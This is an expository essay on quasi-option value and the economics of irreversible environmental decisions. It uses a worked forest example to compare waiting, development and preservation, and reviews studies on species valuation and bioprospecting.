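Decision analysts define the expected value of information as the value of the best plan when information is coming, minus the value of the best plan when it is not. The title of Conrad's 1980 article, *Quasi-Option Value and the Expected Value of Information*, links this measure to Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value. The two are easy to equate because both measure a gain from learning.

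Fisher and Hanemann explain why quasi-option value (QOV) is not quite the same as the value of information. QOV is a conditional value of information, the gain from news given that the planner leaves the land alone in the first period. The ordinary value of information has no such condition, so the planner can choose the best first step, including immediate development, both with and without the prospect of news.

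A planner who is free to develop today should therefore pay at most 5 for the chemists' report. If the law already forbade development in the first period, the report would be worth up to 35.

Fisher and Hanemann compare QOV with the ordinary value of information in the three possible cases. If the planner would leave the land alone with or without news, the two are equal. If the planner would develop at once in either case, the news has no value, but QOV is still positive. At a probability of 0.10, for instance, QOV is 14, though a report on the forest's plants is worth nothing to a planner who will clear it anyway. If the news would lead the planner to wait instead of develop, it has some value, but less than QOV. The news cannot lead the planner to develop instead of wait, so QOV is never smaller than the ordinary value of information.

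Hanemann described the two as distinct, with one setting a limit on the other, and warned that some of the results change when the planner can develop part of the tract. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* disputes the limit even for the all-or-nothing choice, and gives cases in which real option value is larger than QOV. The farm becomes such a case if clearing costs reduce its first-period income from 50 to 15. Developing now is then worth 75, and the other three figures stay the same. The real option value is 115 − 75, or 40, while QOV is still 35.

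But this does not refute Hanemann. Real option value compares the informed planner with one who must choose now or never, whereas the value of information uses a planner who can also wait but will learn nothing. With these figures, the planner who learns nothing would wait and farm later, for a value of 80, so the information is worth 35, the same as QOV. The extra 5 in the real option value comes from being allowed to delay, which would be worthwhile here even if no chemist examined the plant.

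Drawing on Hanemann's work, Aslaksen and Synnestvedt point out that news also has a conditional value for a planner who has already developed the land, though here that value is zero. QOV is the difference between the two conditional values, 35 − 0. If the planner could cheaply restore the forest and its plant, the report would be useful after development too, and the difference would shrink.

### Counting the same chance twice

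Environmental economists often divide the value of a natural area into parts, such as use value and existence value, and call the sum its total economic value. Lists of these parts often include quasi-option value (QOV). The OECD says this is wrong and quotes a textbook by Freeman and colleagues, who call QOV "a benefit of adopting better decision-making procedures" and not a part of what people value in the resource.

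Unlike existence value, which reflects people's attitude to the forest, the forest's QOV depends on the price of crops. If the farm's later income fell from 60 to 40, QOV would fall from 35 to 30, even if the forest stayed the same and people cared about it just as much. This is because QOV is the difference in value between two ways of planning for the forest, and it changes whenever either use of the land becomes more or less attractive.

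Whether it is correct to add QOV depends on the figure it is added to. An analyst who has valued waiting at 80, assuming that no news will come, has left out the value of learning, and adding 35 gives the correct total of 115. If the analyst has valued permanent preservation at 70, adding 35 is not enough, because the simple option value is still missing. An analyst who has already valued waiting with news at 115 should add nothing, because that figure includes the value of learning.

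The last mistake can reverse a decision. At a probability of 0.20, waiting with news is worth 108, slightly less than the 110 from developing now. Adding the QOV of 28 a second time raises the figure to 136, so the analyst wrongly recommends waiting. An analyst who always made this error would wait whenever the probability was above about 0.11, although the true threshold is about 0.21.

The same double counting can happen less visibly when the figures come from surveys. In a 2010 study that the OECD describes, Elisabetta Strazzera and colleagues asked residents of a town in Sardinia about plans for a nearby wetland, and told some of them that there was more to learn about its scientific and cultural value. These people appeared willing to pay a significant premium for plans that avoided irreversible steps. Such answers already include some value for the chance to learn, so an analyst who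 added a separately calculated QOV would count that value twice.

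## When the argument for waiting fails

In the forest example, waiting is worth $115 million and developing now is worth $110 million. Because the difference is only $5 million, a small weakness in any premise can reverse the decision. A less accurate study reverses it, and so does a successor who might ignore the results. The argument also depends on four other doubtful premises: that news will arrive, that clearing is final, that leaving the forest alone keeps both uses open, and that the planner has to treat the tract as a single block.

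### News that may never come

Suppose the chemists have only a probability q of finishing their study before the second period. If they finish, the later benefit averages 95. If they do not, the planner farms the land and gets 60. Waiting is therefore worth

20 + 95q + 60(1 − q) = 80 + 35q

Waiting is worth more than 110 only when q is above 30/35, or about 0.86. When q is 0.80, waiting is worth 108, so the planner should clear the land at once, even though quasi-option value (QOV) is still 28.

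Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, prove that the direction of Arrow and Fisher's result still holds after this change. However small q is, a planner who might receive news never preserves less than one who certainly will not. But in the forest example, the ordinary value of information is zero until q reaches 0.86.

MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, observes that people often recommend delay simply because a step is hard to reverse. Delay is better than acting now only if the decision-maker expects to know more later, or expects the step to become more beneficial. The first condition is hard to meet for a plant that nobody has studied, because someone has to collect it, pay for the tests and know what to test for before the decision is due.

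### News that comes only from development

Arrow and Fisher assumed independent learning, in which information arrives whatever the planner does. Under dependent learning, it arrives only if the planner takes a particular first step. Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, objected that this step may be development itself. If a planner can find out what development will bring only by trying it, they learn nothing about it by leaving the land alone.

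Fisher and Hanemann agreed that the case for some development is stronger if only development can supply the information, and said that this point needed no algebra. But they disputed how often this happens. An oil company that wants to know whether the seabed off California holds oil in commercial quantities has to drill exploratory wells. In most of the decisions to which economists had applied QOV, however, the main uncertainty concerned the benefits of preservation or the environmental costs of development. Biologists can resolve that uncertainty without clearing any land, for instance by studying the medicinal properties of native plants. A proposal to develop a tract may prompt such research, but the information still comes from the research.

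The effect of dependent learning also varies with how much land the planner has to clear to get the information. Freeman assumed that any clearing would bring full information. Suppose that clearing 1% of the tract would settle whether the forest or the farm will be worth more. The planner then gets 110 per unit of land on that 1% and 115 on the rest, for a total of 114.95. Clearing everything is worth 110, and clearing nothing, which brings no information, is worth 80, so the best plan is to clear the 1% and wait.

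A planner who overlooked this kind of learning would have cleared the whole tract, so applying Freeman's point here saves 99% of the forest. If the chance of a useful plant were one in two, the same planner would have preserved everything, and applying Freeman's point would mean losing 1%.

The result is much less favourable to the forest if small clearings teach little. Attanasi and Montesano consider a case in which the probability of news rises in proportion to the area cleared. They give the example of felling trees to discover whether a species will die out, where the first few trees reveal very little. If the planner keeps a share c of the tract, the news arrives with probability 1 − c, and it is useful only on the share that remains. With the forest figures, the plan is worth

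110 + 5c − 35c²

The planner does best to keep about 7% of the land (c ≈ 0.07) and clear the rest. Keeping that 7% gains less than 0.2.

News may also come from both the chemists' own work and clearing. Suppose the chemists have a 0.80 chance of finishing without any clearing, and clearing raises the probability of news in proportion to the area cleared, reaching certainty if the whole tract is cleared. Without the extra information from clearing, the planner would develop everything, because waiting is worth only 108. The extra information makes it best to keep about 36% of the tract, a plan worth 110.9. Attanasi and Montesano call the gain from partial clearing the "testing value" and conclude that it can lead a planner to preserve more.

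Some information, such as how the plant depends on its pollinators, can be learned only from a living forest. Losing the chance to learn it does not change the figures in the example, because a planner who had cleared the land could not have used the information anyway.

### Learning what people will want

Waiting can also bring news about people's preferences. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, points out that future preferences for what nature provides may be uncertain, which makes the benefits of preserving it uncertain too. Suppose chemists have already ruled out a drug, but there is a one in four chance that people will come to value the forest at $200 million. The arithmetic is the same as before, and waiting is worth $115 million.

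*Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation* (Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal, 1998) uses a different model and reaches a result less favourable to conservation. In the model, a society uses up a fixed stock of a resource over time. At an unknown date, people's enjoyment of each amount they consume will be multiplied by a factor that may be above or below one. If the factor averages exactly one, society should use the resource just as fast as if it knew that tastes would never change. For example, one chance in three that enjoyment doubles and two chances in three that it halves give no extra reason to conserve. The uncertainty justifies slower use only if people today expect their successors to value the resource more on average.

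The two results differ because the news can change the decision in only one case. Doubling the enjoyment from every unit of a resource does not change the best way to spread the remaining units over time, so a society that learned of the change would keep its plan, and the news would have no QOV. In the forest example, the later generation must choose between the forest and a farm, and a change in how much it values the forest can reverse that choice.

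Beltratti and colleagues also studied an asset, such as a forest, that people value both for what they take from it and for what they leave standing. Only their enjoyment of the standing stock is uncertain. Society may then need to keep more or less of the asset than if tastes were fixed, and it should keep less when that enjoyment is unlikely to increase. An earlier discussion paper, *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992), had concluded that uncertain future preferences can provide "powerful motives for conservation", in some conditions equivalent to a lower discount rate. The later results show that the motive depends on which way tastes are likely to change.

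Beltratti and colleagues observe that, over a few decades, people in industrial countries have come to value clean air, rainforests and biodiversity much more. This is some evidence of how tastes may change, but they call it casual empiricism and add that later generations might be content with a more synthetic world. A planner also has to decide whether a mere change of taste should count. A planner who thinks a forest is worthless, and that its future admirers would be mistaken, has no reason to keep it for them.

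### If the loss can be undone at a cost

The argument treats clearing as final. Suppose instead that a later planner could bring back the plant and its forest for R million dollars. If the plant proved useful, the planner would give up the farm's 60, pay R and get the 200. This is worth doing when R is below 140, and developing now is then worth

50 + 0.25 × (200 − R) + 0.75 × 60 = 145 − 0.25R

Developing now beats waiting when R is below 120.

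| Cost of bringing back the plant and forest | Develop now | Wait, learn, then decide | Best choice today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 | 115 | Develop |
| 60 | 130 | 115 | Develop |
| 120 | 115 | 115 | Either |
| 130 | 112.5 | 115 | Wait |
| 140 or more | 110 | 115 | Wait |

Waiting can be the worse choice even when restoration is extremely expensive. Restoration here costs 100, twice what the farm earns in the first period, but the planner has only a one-in-four chance of having to pay it, so the expected cost is 25. Waiting costs 30 in lost income whatever the chemists find.

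Above 140, nobody would find it worthwhile to restore the forest, so whether anyone could do so makes no difference to the decision. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, therefore distinguish economic from technical irreversibility. In their example, the owners of a steel mill beside a lake could later convert the mill into a bowling alley that causes no pollution, but the mill is economically irreversible if nobody expects that the conversion could ever pay. Conversely, a pollution policy that permanently eliminates a lake's trout need not be economically irreversible if people care much more about the policy's other effects.

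The case for waiting depends on when the damage becomes permanent, as well as on cost. Fisher and Hanemann studied lakes that recover slowly, or never, after the flow of pollution stops. The damage may become permanent only after several years, so an authority that has let the pollution continue can still use information that arrives before then. In that situation, the prospect of learning may strengthen or weaken the case for acting at once. They expected that it would usually strengthen it, but considered this a question for case studies. The same would be true of the forest if the plant's seeds stayed alive in the ploughed soil until the chemists reported.

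### Seed banks, frozen cells and recreated animals

For a few species, stored samples already make extinction less final. The interrupted brome, an English grass, disappeared from the wild in 1972, and botanists reintroduced it in 2004 from plants descended from seed a collector had kept. In the forest example, suppose restoring the plant and forest would cost 60, and botanists could test stored seeds before anyone spent the money. Clearing the land and banking the seeds is then better than waiting if the seeds have more than a one-in-four chance of growing.

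Many plants cannot be stored in ordinary seed banks, which have to dry the seeds. In *Nature Plants* in 2018, Wyse, Dickie and Willis estimated that 36% of critically endangered plant species have seeds that do not survive drying. Botanists can freeze tissue from some of these plants in liquid nitrogen, but this is harder and costs more. No bank can hold species that nobody has collected, and the value of those species is the most uncertain.

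Animals are harder to bring back. Spanish and French researchers froze skin cells from the last Pyrenean ibex, a kind of wild goat, before she died in 2000. In 2003 a domestic-goat hybrid gave birth to a clone, which died within minutes because of a lung defect. Even a healthy clone would have had no male of her kind to mate with. Cloning has worked better where the species still exists. American conservationists have cloned a black-footed ferret from cells frozen in 1988, and in 2024 one of the clones bore young. This restored lost genetic variety to a small population, but it required living ferrets as mates and related animals as surrogate mothers.

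In April 2025, Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, which died out more than 10,000 years ago. Its scientists had made 20 changes to 14 genes in grey wolf cells and cloned three pups from them. The company estimates that the two species' genomes are about 99.5% identical, which leaves some 12 million differences. Canid specialists at the International Union for Conservation of Nature concluded that the pups were neither dire wolves nor adequate substitutes for them. Beth Shapiro, the company's chief scientist, later agreed that they were grey wolves with 20 edits.

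Whether an approximate copy is good enough depends on why people wanted the species. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, distinguishes the economist's concern with staying flexible from the view that some environmental losses differ in kind from others. A copy that makes the same drug would satisfy a planner who wanted only the drug, but it would do little for someone who valued the original species and its history. It might also fail a planner who wanted to keep future uses open, because researchers can copy only the traits they already know about, and quasi-option value comes from traits that nobody has yet discovered.

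### When waiting also closes off a choice

The model assumes that a planner who leaves the forest alone can still farm it later, but the farming company may not wait. If it leaves and is not replaced, with probability m, a planner who waits and finds the plant useless will have neither a drug nor a farm. Waiting is then worth 115 − 45m, and developing now is better if m is above one in nine. If the company is certain to leave, waiting is worth 70, the same as preserving the forest for good.

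Spending money can be as irreversible as losing a forest. The OECD counts any decision as irreversible if it commits resources or creates costs that nobody can later recover. This matters most in climate policy, where both acting and waiting have lasting effects. Carbon dioxide emitted today will warm the planet for a very long time. But if a government orders power companies to replace their coal plants and warming proves milder than expected, nobody can recover the cost.

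In 1995, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change described a trade-off in which cutting emissions rapidly risks scrapping equipment early for no reason, while delay risks even faster cuts later that would also force early scrapping. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) quotes this description and cites a 1996 model by Charles Kolstad of a society that could not reduce its emission controls once it had introduced them. In that model, the prospect of learning did not justify stricter controls at the start.

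Irreversibility alone therefore does not justify waiting. The planner has to ask which first step leaves more freedom to act on new information. For the forest, that still means preserving it, unless the company is likely to leave. In climate policy, it depends on how long the equipment lasts, how much it costs and how severe the warming might be.

### Clearing part of the tract

Fisher and Hanemann's all-or-nothing model treats every hectare as equally valuable, but a plant does not need every hectare of a forest. Suppose it can survive on a tenth of the tract and would still be worth 200 if it proved useful. The planner can farm nine-tenths of the land at once and wait only on the rest:

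| Part of the plan | Worth ($ million) |
|---|---|
| First period: 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 20 | 47 |
| Later farm income from the nine-tenths | 54 |
| Later value of the reserve: 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 6 | 54.5 |
| Total | 155.5 |

This is far better than leaving the whole forest alone, at 115, or clearing all of it, at 110. QOV is now only 4.5. Without any news, the planner would keep the reserve for good, since its expected value is 50, compared with 6 as farmland. The argument for waiting supports protecting as much land as the species needs, which may be a small part of the tract.

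Once the planner can clear any amount of land, the prospect of learning no longer necessarily reduces development. Larry Epstein gave a general test in 1980, based on how much clearing one more hectare today would add to or subtract from later benefits under each belief the planner might come to hold. More information spreads those possible beliefs further apart. The planner should clear less today if this lowers the extra hectare's average contribution to later benefits, and more if it raises it.

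Epstein found cases of both kinds. In one, a person divides wealth over three periods and will learn the return on savings before making the second decision. Saving more in the first period keeps more options open. But the person will also be able to use the savings better after learning the return, and someone who strongly prefers a steady standard of living will want to enjoy part of that gain now. Such a person saves less because the information is coming, which is the opposite of the irreversibility effect.

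In 1984, Xavier Freixas and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed that the effect holds if the planner's total benefit has a single peak, rising up to the best first choice and falling after it. They also constructed an example with more than one peak in which the effect fails, and took this to mean that the single peak was essential.

Gollier and colleagues examined a product that people enjoy now and that may later prove toxic, with damage that depends on total consumption. Better science has two opposing effects. It lets people adjust their later consumption, which makes them better off on average and less worried about consuming today. It also makes their future less predictable, because they will act on the good or bad news they receive. Prudent people, in the economist's sense of those who save more when their future is riskier, respond to this unpredictability by consuming less now.

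In this model, the prospect of better science justifies caution only if prudence is more than twice as strong as risk aversion. For a commonly used family of preferences, this means relative risk aversion must be below one. A person whose relative risk aversion is one would be indifferent to a coin toss that would either double or halve their consumption, so the condition holds only for people who would accept that bet. In a simulation with relative risk aversion of 0.5, better information cut early consumption from 10 units to 4, and to less than 2 when nobody could remove the toxic product later. With relative risk aversion of 2 and no limit on removing the product, better information increased early consumption.

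In the same work, Gollier and colleagues isolate the effect of keeping options open and find that it always favours caution, so the results above do not show that irreversibility itself favours early consumption. The opposing effect arises because past consumption also harms people directly, whether or not it limits their later choices.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the irreversibility effect holds much more widely than this literature suggests. They point out that the conditions proposed by Freixas and Laffont and by Gollier and colleagues guarantee the effect, but it can also hold without them. They demonstrate this with a slightly altered version of Freixas and Laffont's example, which still breaks the single-peak condition but in which the prospect of learning again leads to the more flexible choice.

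They also reinterpreted another of Epstein's cases, in which a firm buys machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. The prospect of learning the price makes some firms buy fewer machines and others more, which Epstein took as a failure of the effect. Narain and colleagues reply that fewer machines do not always mean more flexibility. A firm with few machines can vary its output more if workers can easily replace machines, but a firm with many machines can vary it more if they cannot. In both cases, the prospect of learning the price moves the firm towards the number of machines that lets it vary output more. This defence depends on measuring flexibility by output, which is reasonable for a firm, but not every other decision has an obvious equivalent.

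That leaves two real exceptions, which Narain and colleagues consider special and probably unimportant in practice. One is Freixas and Laffont's original example, which has an unusual pattern of benefits, and the other is the saver who wants a steady standard of living. In their simulations, the effect failed only when people were unwilling to accept less in one period in exchange for more in another, and risk aversion was not the cause. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also attributes the failure to this unwillingness.

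The second exception may not be rare. In the standard model of saving, people whose relative risk aversion is above one resist shifting consumption between periods so strongly that the effect no longer holds. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of relative risk aversion from 0.1 to 100. The exception hardly matters for a single forest, because an ordinary cost-benefit analysis adds up the benefits of each period. It matters more for a decision such as climate policy, which could change a whole society's standard of living.

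### Whether people respond to the prospect of news

Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect*, tested whether people behave as Henry's theory predicts. They framed the first decision as choosing a portfolio and the later one as making an investment, and varied how much information participants could expect in between. Participants who expected more information took less irreversible positions at first, and Rauchs and Willinger concluded that the data strongly supported Henry's theory.

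The participants knew that information was coming because the experimenters had made it part of the task. Officials deciding about a forest have to recognize for themselves that they might learn more later.

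## How large the value is for a species

### A wild relative of maize

Fisher and Hanemann made one of the few attempts to calculate quasi-option value (QOV) for a single plant, a wild Mexican grass that might give farmers a perennial maize. They describe the case as partly realistic and partly hypothetical. The grass, a form of teosinte, grows high in the Sierra de Manantlán in Jalisco. It also resists several major virus diseases of maize, but the calculation covers only the benefit of not having to replant.

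The realistic part is the American maize market, for which Fisher and Hanemann use simplified supply and demand curves from an earlier statistical study. With these curves, farmers sell about 6.5 billion bushels a year at about $2 each and would grow none below $1.97. A perennial variety would lower their costs. In the best case, the price at which they start to grow maize falls to $1.25, and farmers and buyers together gain $6.82 billion a year.

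Fisher and Hanemann assumed the other figures. In their example, the new maize has a one in four chance of bringing any benefit, and if it does, every cost saving up to the best case is equally likely. Developing the tract instead would bring up to $7 billion a year, with a 90% chance of a positive return. They chose $7 billion to be of the same order of magnitude as the best result from the maize.

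On these assumptions, the expected later benefit is $3.111 billion a year from development and $0.763 billion from preservation. A planner who expected no new information would therefore plan to develop the tract later in any case, and would develop it now if that earned even slightly more than preservation in the first period. If new information is coming, development has to earn at least $0.328 billion more than preservation in the first period. Fisher and Hanemann call this amount "option value", but it is quasi-option value, not option value as Weisbrod defined it.

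About $0.30 billion of the QOV comes from futures in which the new maize succeeds and is worth more than development. The other $0.03 billion comes from futures in which the maize fails but development would have lost money, a loss the planner could avoid by waiting. If the maize had a one in forty chance of success instead of one in four, QOV would be only about $0.07 billion, and more than half of that would come from avoiding this loss, which is unrelated to maize.

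The $7 billion is hard to believe for a remote mountain tract. Suppose instead that development would bring a guaranteed $10 million a year. Preserving the tract would then be much better even without news, and QOV would be only about $7.5 million, because the planner could use the news only to develop the tract if the maize failed. A small QOV may therefore mean that the choice is obvious.

Fisher and Hanemann admit to "cheating" on the probability, because botanists had already found the grass. They suggest reading the result as the tract's value in 1976, the year before the discovery. But in 1976 nobody had reason to give that mountainside a one-in-four chance of improving the world's maize. They say a real study would have to survey the tract's plants and animals and then guess the probability.

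### Forests in Brazil, Thailand and Costa Rica

Other economists have valued whole forests, which avoids having to pick out one promising plant. *Irreversibility and uncertainty in species valuation* (Brooks, 1994) models a forest whose species bring a flow of benefits that varies at random and stops for good if policy makers clear the land. Clearing brings known profits from timber and from farming or ranching. In one version of the model, the benefits change in many small random steps, as share prices do in standard finance models, and in another they also jump suddenly. The numerical examples use figures from studies of the Brazilian Amazon. Brooks concluded that uncertainty about species justifies protecting more forest than a comparison of present values would.

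The size of the option value depends on how strongly the benefits of keeping the forest fluctuate. Suppose they have no tendency to rise or fall, the discount rate is 5%, and a typical year changes them by 10%. By the standard formula for such models, a planner should clear the forest only when its expected benefits are worth less than 73% of the profits from clearing. If a typical year changes them by 20%, the threshold falls to 54%. These effects are large, but the size of the yearly change is hard to establish. A share trader can estimate it from past prices, but a species that nobody uses has no price, so the analyst has to assume a figure.

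Albers, Fisher and Hanemann (1995), in *Valuation and Management of Tropical Forests*, distinguish preservation, development and an intermediate use, such as planting crops among the trees. A planner can move from preservation to either of the others, and from the intermediate use to development, but never back. Tropical soils are poor and most of the nutrients are in the vegetation, so a cleared forest may not regrow, especially where hardy grasses invade. Applying this to a forested area in Thailand, they found that, at realistic levels of benefit, planning with later information in mind could lead to more preservation than the usual expected-value method.

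The structure of a model of this kind can determine its conclusion. *Modeling ecological constraints on tropical forest management*, a comment on a related model that Albers published alone, argues that the model's structure is biased against development throughout and that a general model would give ambiguous results.

Bulte, van Soest and colleagues (2002), in *Forest Conservation in Costa Rica*, compared QOV with other reasons for keeping a forest. They calculated how much primary forest the humid part of the country should keep when the benefits of leaving it standing are uncertain but rising. They used stochastic dynamic programming, which works backwards from the future to find the best decision at each date for each possible state of the world. Uncertainty had a substantial effect on how much forest to keep, but the upward trend in the forest's benefits and payments from other countries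 for the benefits they receive from it mattered more. Without those payments, further deforestation might be justified.

In the running forest example, such a payment can outweigh QOV. Developing now is worth $110 million, preserving for good $70 million and waiting with news $115 million. Suppose foreign governments would pay $40 million in the second period if the forest is still standing. Preserving for good is then worth $110 million, as much as developing now, and waiting with news is worth $125 million. QOV falls from $35 million to $15 million, because the planner would now keep the forest even without news. Most of the case for waiting now comes from the payment, an ordinary benefit that an appraiser could have entered in the accounts from the start.

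The OECD interprets the Costa Rican study the same way and finds the earlier work by Albers and colleagues consistent with it. The OECD warns, however, that there is too little evidence to say whether the result holds generally.

None of these results allows for the time a species takes to disappear. After people clear a habitat, small populations may survive in what is left and die out decades later. Ecologists call these future losses an extinction debt. Leroux, Martin and Goeschl added this delay to the theory in *Optimal Conservation, Extinction Debt, and the Augmented Quasi-Option Value* (2009). A planner who counts only the extinctions so far will underestimate the damage from clearing. But the delay can also weaken the case for saving a particular tract. If earlier clearing nearby has doomed the plant in the forest example, leaving this forest alone will not save it. Waiting is the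 better choice only if the chance that the plant is already doomed is below one in seven.

Surveys are another way to measure quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann proposed asking the responsible official what it would be worth, if nobody develops the land now, to learn the future benefits of both uses before making the later decision. They concede that the question is complex and suits an expert better than the general public. The answer may also depend on whether the interviewer asks how much the official would pay for the information or how much compensation they would want for going without it.

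In a 2008 study that the OECD describes, Corrigan and colleagues asked 158 people a related question about improving the water of Clear Lake in Iowa. If the project went ahead at once, people would lose a year in which they could learn how much the improvement was worth to them. They valued that year at more than 75% of the average amount they would pay for cleaner water. This large figure comes from a small sample, and it counts against the environmental project because the commitment here was to clean up the lake.

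### Other species that can do the same job

So far the forest example has assumed that the plant has no substitute. But another plant or a synthetic drug might serve some of the same uses. The planner then loses less by destroying the forest, since it is worth keeping only for what the plant adds beyond the substitute.

| Part of the 200 that a substitute would supply | What the plant adds | Develop now | Wait, learn, then decide | QOV |
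|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 110 | 115 | 35 |
| 20 | 180 | 110 | 110 | 30 |
| 60 | 140 | 110 | 100 | 20 |
| 140 | 60 | 110 | 80 | 0 |

A substitute that supplies 20 of the 200 removes the advantage of waiting, and with anything better the planner should develop now. If the substitute supplies 140, the plant adds no more than the farm would earn, so QOV is zero. Now suppose the substitute is uncertain, and the planner will learn before the later decision whether some other surviving species contains the same drug. Developing now is better if the chance that one does is above one in seven.

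For many plants, there is a considerable chance that another species could serve the same use, because close relatives tend to share their chemistry. Andrew Solow and Stephen Polasky (*Choices*, 1999) give the example of an anti-cancer drug that chemists can derive from the bark of the Pacific yew or from the needles of the European and Himalayan yews. They conclude that it may be reasonable to move conservation money away from an endangered species whose close relatives are safe. Chemists may also learn to make the drug without any plant, which would remove this reason for protecting the source species.

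### The search for new drugs

In the early 1990s many people hoped that drug companies would pay to save the rainforest. The American company Merck agreed to pay Costa Rica's National Biodiversity Institute $1 million in advance, plus royalties on any product, for access to its collections. The institute's director speculated that such income would soon exceed the $300 million a year the country earned from coffee exports, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *The Trouble with Ecosystem Services*.

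In *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*, Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996) calculated an upper limit on what a company would pay to keep one more species available. They called this the value of the "marginal species" and found it modest even under favourable assumptions.

In their model, a company looking for a particular drug tests species one at a time and stops at the first success. Each test costs c, each species has the same probability p of containing the drug, and a success is worth R. If n other species are available, one more is worth

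(pR − c)(1 − p)ⁿ

The first bracket is the expected profit from testing the extra species. The second term is the probability that every other species has failed. If one had succeeded, the company would already have its drug. This value includes the gain from learning, because the company keeps the species only to test it.

The calculation used 250,000 plant species, a cost of $3,600 per test and a payoff of $450 million per success. With these figures, the value of an extra species varies with p as follows.

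| Chance that a species contains the drug | Expected profit from testing it | Chance that all the others fail | Value of one more species, per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 in 100,000 | $900 | 8.2% | $74 |
| 1.2 in 100,000 | $1,800 | 5.0% | $90 |
| 2 in 100,000 | $5,400 | 0.67% | $36 |
| 4 in 100,000 | $14,400 | 0.0045% | $0.65 |
| 10 in 100,000 | $41,400 | 1 in 72 billion | almost nothing |

An extra species is unlikely to contain a very rare drug, and the company will almost certainly have found a more common one elsewhere. If the chance that a species contains the drug is below 0.8 in 100,000, a test costs more than its expected return, so nobody would search. Simpson and colleagues used 1.2 in 100,000, the probability that gives the extra species its highest value.

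The whole collection of species is still worth a great deal. At that probability, a single search has a 95% chance of success and an expected profit of about $140 million, but losing one species reduces the expected profit by only $90. Simpson and Sedjo (1996), in *Investments in Biodiversity Prospecting and Incentives for Conservation*, compare this to the paradox of diamonds and water. Water is essential to life, but one more litre is cheap because there is so much of it. They also concluded that conservationists were unlikely to raise the value of the marginal species much by paying for faster testing, because a company that valued the species highly would already have bought the equipment to reach it sooner.

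Simpson and colleagues also estimated the value of a hectare of land for the species it supports. They assumed about ten and a half searches a year for ever and a discount rate of 10%, which gives the marginal species a present value of about $9,400. But on average a hectare supports only a small fraction of a species that grows nowhere else, and most species also live on neighbouring hectares. Ecologists describe this with the species-area curve, in which the number of species rises more slowly than the area. On the curve used here, a region that loses half its habitat loses only about 16% of its species. Across the eighteen regions they studied, the value of a hectare ranged from $0.20 in California to about $21 in western Ecuador.

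### The reply about better information

Rausser and Small (1999), in *Valuing Research Leads*, objected that no company searches at random. Many plants have evolved chemical defences because they cannot flee animals that eat them, so a fern that thrives among swarms of insects might interest a pesticide maker. Chemists found one anti-coagulant after screening the venom of only seventy snake species. A company will pay extra for a promising species because testing it early may save the cost of testing thousands of others.

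The argument is correct for a species that stands out clearly. Suppose one plant has a one in 1,000 chance of containing the drug, and an unlimited number of other species each have a one in 100,000 chance. Without the promising plant, the company would need 100,000 tests on average. Testing that plant first has a one in 1,000 chance of making all of those tests unnecessary, so it saves 100 tests on average, or 99 after subtracting the test on the plant itself. At $3,600 a test, the plant is worth about $356,000 for each search, while one more ordinary species is worth nothing because the supply is unlimited.

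Rausser and Small concluded from this that when ordinary species are abundant, a more valuable drug does not make the promising plant worth more, because the company would eventually find the drug anyway. Cheaper tests make the plant worth less, because it then saves the company less money.

They then recalculated the value of land in the same eighteen regions, treating an area with more unique plant species as a better place to look. The value rose from $21 to $9,177 a hectare in western Ecuador, and from about $7 to $2,961 in Madagascar. They offered these figures as illustrations, not rigorous estimates, but argued that such sums could be large enough to pay for conservation. They accepted that a species with no known commercial promise would still attract almost no money.

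Costello and Ward (2007), in *Search, bioprospecting, and biodiversity conservation*, tested whether better information explained the gap. Using Rausser and Small's figures, they calculated land values for a company searching in random order. If information were the reason for the gap, the value for western Ecuador should have fallen back to around $21, but it fell only to $8,836. Even when the company searched the worst sites first, the value was still $8,455.

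They then changed the inputs of the 1996 calculation one by one until it matched the later one.

| What differs | Simpson and colleagues | Rausser and Small | Multiplies the value by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of plant species that count | 250,000 | 39,605 | 12.5 |
| Species lost with each hectare | A quarter of a proportional share | A proportional share | 4 |
| Searches a year | 10.52 | 26.43 | 2.5 |
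| Cost of testing a species | $3,600 | $914 | 2.5 |
| Discounting (a coding error) | 10 | 11 | 1.1 |
| Quality of sites | All the same | Some better than others | 1.2 |
| Order of search | Random | Best first | 1.04 |

The largest factor is which substitutes are counted. Rausser and Small counted only plants that grow in the eighteen regions, which excluded most substitutes from the search. A company has no reason to ignore a plant because it grows elsewhere, so the 1996 figure is more realistic on this point.

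Neither team had defended its inputs in detail, so Costello and Ward collected ranges for each input from published research, government reports and testing laboratories. They put the number of plant species at 250,000 to 500,000, the cost of a test at $4,000 to $18,000, and the chance of success at between one in 40,000 and one in 1,000. Across all combinations of these values, the richest region had a mean value of $1.23 a hectare, and 95% of the estimates were below $1.69, though the most favourable combination gave $300.

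When they let some species be over fifty times as promising as others, the mean rose to $14. Rausser and Small were therefore right that information adds value, but it adds far too little to compete with most farming. It also adds value only to species that people already know something about. An unstudied plant counts as an ordinary species in this model, because nobody has a reason to test it early.

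Costello and Ward also estimated the value after a mass extinction. The mean would rise to $60 a hectare if the only surviving plants were the 150,371 known species unique to the world's richest regions, and to $700 if only 62,500 species were left. A species gains value as its substitutes disappear, so drug companies would have a strong reason to pay for conservation only after most plant species were gone.

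Experience until then supported the low estimates. Merck had invested less than $5 million in Costa Rica without making a major discovery that benefited both the company and conservation. The institute's first success came in 2005, when another American company developed an enzyme for cotton manufacturing and a fluorescent marker from Costa Rican organisms.

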